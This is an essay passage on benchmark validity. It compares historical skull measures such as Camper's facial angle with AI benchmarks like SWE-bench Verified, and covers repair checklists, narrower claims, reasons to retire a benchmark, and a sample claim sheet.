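Dentists also avoid the ambiguity of Camper's angle by measuring each jaw separately. In a common method named after Cecil Steiner, the dentist draws a base line from the middle of the skull base to the top of the nose. The angle from this line to the front of the upper jaw averages about 82 degrees, and the angle to the front of the lower jaw averages about 80. If a patient's angles are 86 and 80, the upper jaw is probably too far forward. If they are 82 and 76, the lower jaw is probably too far back. The difference is six degrees in both cases, but the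 patients may need different treatment. The base line also varies between people, so dentists combine several measurements. The claim is modest, and the dentist can easily check it with another X-ray after treatment.

### Repairing a benchmark

For AI benchmarks, the checklist from Bean and colleagues is a good guide to repairs. It has eight recommendations:

1. Define what the benchmark is meant to measure, and say what it leaves out.
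2. Measure only that, for instance by testing separately whether models can produce the required answer format.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range, preferably by random or stratified sampling.
4. If the tasks come from an older test, report its weaknesses and compare results on the two.
5. Prepare for contamination by checking for it and keeping some tasks private.
6. Use statistics to compare models, and report the sample size and margins of error.
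7. Study the wrong answers to find out whether models failed for the intended reason.
8. Justify the claim, by explaining how the tasks and the scoring support it.

Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Its developers realised that arithmetic slips could lower a score meant to reflect reasoning, so they gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would build a calculator into the benchmark by letting models answer with an expression such as 12 × 7 + 5, which the scoring program would calculate. Otherwise one model may beat another because only it had a calculator. They also recommend a set of private problems and point out that the developers never analysed the models' errors.

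Developers don't have to satisfy every item, but Bean and colleagues want them to explain the ones they skip. The most dangerous ones to skip are the definition and the justification. Broca did much of what the other six require. He standardised the instruments, told anthropologists to separate skulls by age and sex, and averaged over whole series, but he didn't show that the angle measured intellect. A developer makes the same kind of repair by adding tasks and error bars to a "reasoning" benchmark without ever explaining why the tasks require reasoning.

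SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bug reports, is a repaired version of SWE-bench, which was released in 2023. The original had vague task descriptions, and some of its tests rejected correct fixes or failed because of unrelated factors such as the operating system. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the result as a more reliable test of models' "ability to solve real-world software issues". OpenAI also had a safety reason for the repair. Its framework for managing risks treated the ability to complete software tasks without help as a key part of the "Medium" level for autonomy, so a test that rejected correct code could make a model look less risky than it was.

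### Claiming less

A developer can often keep the test unchanged and narrow the claim that reports the result. For example, the developer could replace "the model can do software engineering" with "using the stated software, the model made code changes that passed the hidden tests for 400 of 500 bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects". Readers can then see that the tasks did not include other programming languages, designing a new program or finding out what a customer wants.

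The test conditions belong in the sentence that reports the score because they can change the number. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page explains that the research group runs only 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones it could validate on its own systems. If a model passes 400 of those, its score is 82.6 per cent, but on the full set it could be anywhere from 80 to 83.2 per cent, depending on how many of the other 16 it passes. Epoch AI also made major changes to the software around the models in February 2026, so a rise in scores between January and March could come from the software alone.

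The drawback of a narrow claim is that few people care about 500 old bug reports. A company wants to know whether a model can maintain the company's programs, and may feel that the developer has left the hard part to the customer. That is true to some extent, but a broader claim without evidence wouldn't help the company either. The developer can make the broader claim if it supplies evidence for each further step. The company knows what its programs look like and can try the model on a few dozen bugs that its staff have already fixed.

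Narrowing works best when the narrow claim is well supported and useful in itself. "This model can do school mathematics" is a narrower claim than "this model can reason", but it's what a company making homework software needs to know.

### Dropping a benchmark

People usually retire a benchmark when it saturates, meaning that the best models approach the top score. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists saturation as only one of seven grounds for retirement.

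| Ground | Example |
|---|---|
| Saturation | The best models score so close to the maximum that the test can't separate them |
| Contamination | Models have memorised the answers |
| Statistical bias | Nearly all the cases are normal, so a model that never reports a fault scores well |
| Errors in the answers | 57 per cent of the virology questions examined in MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, contained errors |
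| Obsolete task | Unscrambling letters counts as much as reasoning about causes |
| Outdated assumption | Models have to find one planted fact in a long text, but real users need several facts combined |
| Changed meanings | The words or labels no longer mean what they did when people wrote the test |

Saturation is arguably the least serious of these grounds, because the claim may still be true. A model that scores 97 per cent on school mathematics can very probably do school mathematics, even if the test can no longer rank it against competing models. A saturated test that costs little to run is also useful for checking that a new version hasn't lost an old ability. If one of the other grounds applies, the score has stopped supporting the claim or may never have supported it. This can happen even when the best models score far below the maximum.

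The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. It audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required details that didn't matter, such as a function called "get_annotation" that the task description never mentioned. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for. In one case the tests covered three bugs, only one of which was in the description.

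The faulty tasks make up about 16 per cent of the set. If no model could pass them legitimately, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent, and the best models were already close to that. Some of the solutions were also in the models' training data, so a further rise might have reflected memorisation more than skill. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the score and asked other developers to do the same.

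SWE-bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI recommended, soon turned out to be faulty too. This looks a little like the succession of facial angles, where each version had to answer objections to the last. But OpenAI told people to disregard the scores, whereas Broca looked for a version that would save the ranking. Another difference is that there is plenty of evidence outside these tests, including working software, that models can program, so it makes sense to keep looking for a good test of that ability.

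San Joaquin and colleagues distinguish full retirement from partial retirement, in which the developers correct or remove the bad parts and publish a new version. Partial retirement can often fix contamination and statistical bias, but usually not an obsolete task or a false assumption, because then the test measures the wrong thing. In either case, they want a public report that gives the reasons, names any alternative and explains how to interpret old scores. The version number should appear beside every score, so that nobody mistakenly compares results from two different tests.

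San Joaquin and colleagues doubt that AI companies will retire benchmarks unprompted. Companies have little reason to retire a test on which their models look good, and changing tests breaks the continuity of rankings and may undermine earlier announcements. The people who built the benchmark also have reputations to protect. San Joaquin and colleagues therefore suggest that outside bodies publish lists of retired benchmarks. In the European Union, for example, the AI Office could list those that no longer work for testing dangerous abilities, and companies would have to update the documents they publish about their models. OpenAI's decision shows that companies sometimes act without being told to, but a list would be useful for tests whose creators have moved on to other work. It would need the appeals process that San Joaquin and colleagues propose, since companies might lobby to have an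 unflattering test retired.

### Who benefits from a benchmark

*The Benchmark Trap* argues more broadly that flawed tests survive because high scores bring prestige, citations, customers and trust. Competing for the highest scores takes a lot of computing power, so most of these rewards go to a few rich laboratories. The most popular benchmarks also increasingly come from well-funded institutions, and other researchers then have to aim their work at those benchmarks to get noticed.

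Most popular benchmarks for language models test only English. Good data in a less common language is expensive to collect and won't raise the score, so developers have less reason to pay for it. Researchers who work on such languages get little recognition. *The Benchmark Trap* describes these effects as forms of oppression, using categories from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. It attributes the harm mainly to many people following ordinary professional norms, and does not accuse most researchers of bad intentions. It considers the harm avoidable because powerful laboratories could change those norms.

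Some of its examples involve more than ordinary norms. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and used its results to advertise the model o3. OpenAI and Epoch AI, which made the benchmark, kept their partnership quiet until the announcement and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the results for the Llama 4 models had been "fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks.

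The argument is convincing about which tests become popular and what they leave out. Its case for scepticism about claims of human-like reasoning is less convincing because it relies on the fact that the people making those claims profit from them. A financial interest is a good reason to check a claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. OpenAI also stood to gain from announcing a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and the proof was correct.

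One reply is that imperfect public tests are better than none. *The Benchmark Trap* accepts that nobody has a better alternative yet and that science needs shared standards. Without public tests, customers would have to rely on demonstrations and private results chosen by the seller. This would give large companies more power and make it harder for a small laboratory to prove that its model is good. Outsiders can also find faults in a public test more easily than in a secret one.

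This is a good argument for keeping a flawed test if its score has some connection with the claim and users know the flaws. It doesn't justify keeping every test: anyone could check a facial angle with a pencil and a side view of a head, but people would have been better off with no measure of intellect than with that one.

### A claim sheet

Users are more likely to know about a measure's flaws if the developer publishes them beside the score. One page is enough. The example below uses SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI still lists with the label "Flawed".

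| | Facial angle | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| **Construct** | Intellect, according to Cuvier and his followers | Ability to solve real software problems |
| **Procedure** | Measure the angle between the facial line and a line through the ear opening; state which version | Give the model 500 bug reports from 12 Python projects and run hidden tests on its fixes; state the software and any tasks left out |
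| **Irrelevant influences** | Jaw and tooth size, age, lost teeth, brow ridges, height of the ear | Solutions seen in training, tests that reject correct code, the software around the model |
| **Other measures** | Skulls with very different shapes can have the same angle | SWE-bench Pro covers similar work but has many faulty tasks of its own |
| **Outside results** | None for the angle; head length had a correlation of only about 0.1 with students' results | In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers were slower with AI tools, including a model that had scored 62.3 per cent |
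| **Permitted claim** | "This profile has an angle of 70 degrees by Camper's lines." Nothing about intellect | "With this software, the model passed the tests for this share of these tasks, and may have seen some of the solutions." Nothing about programming in general |
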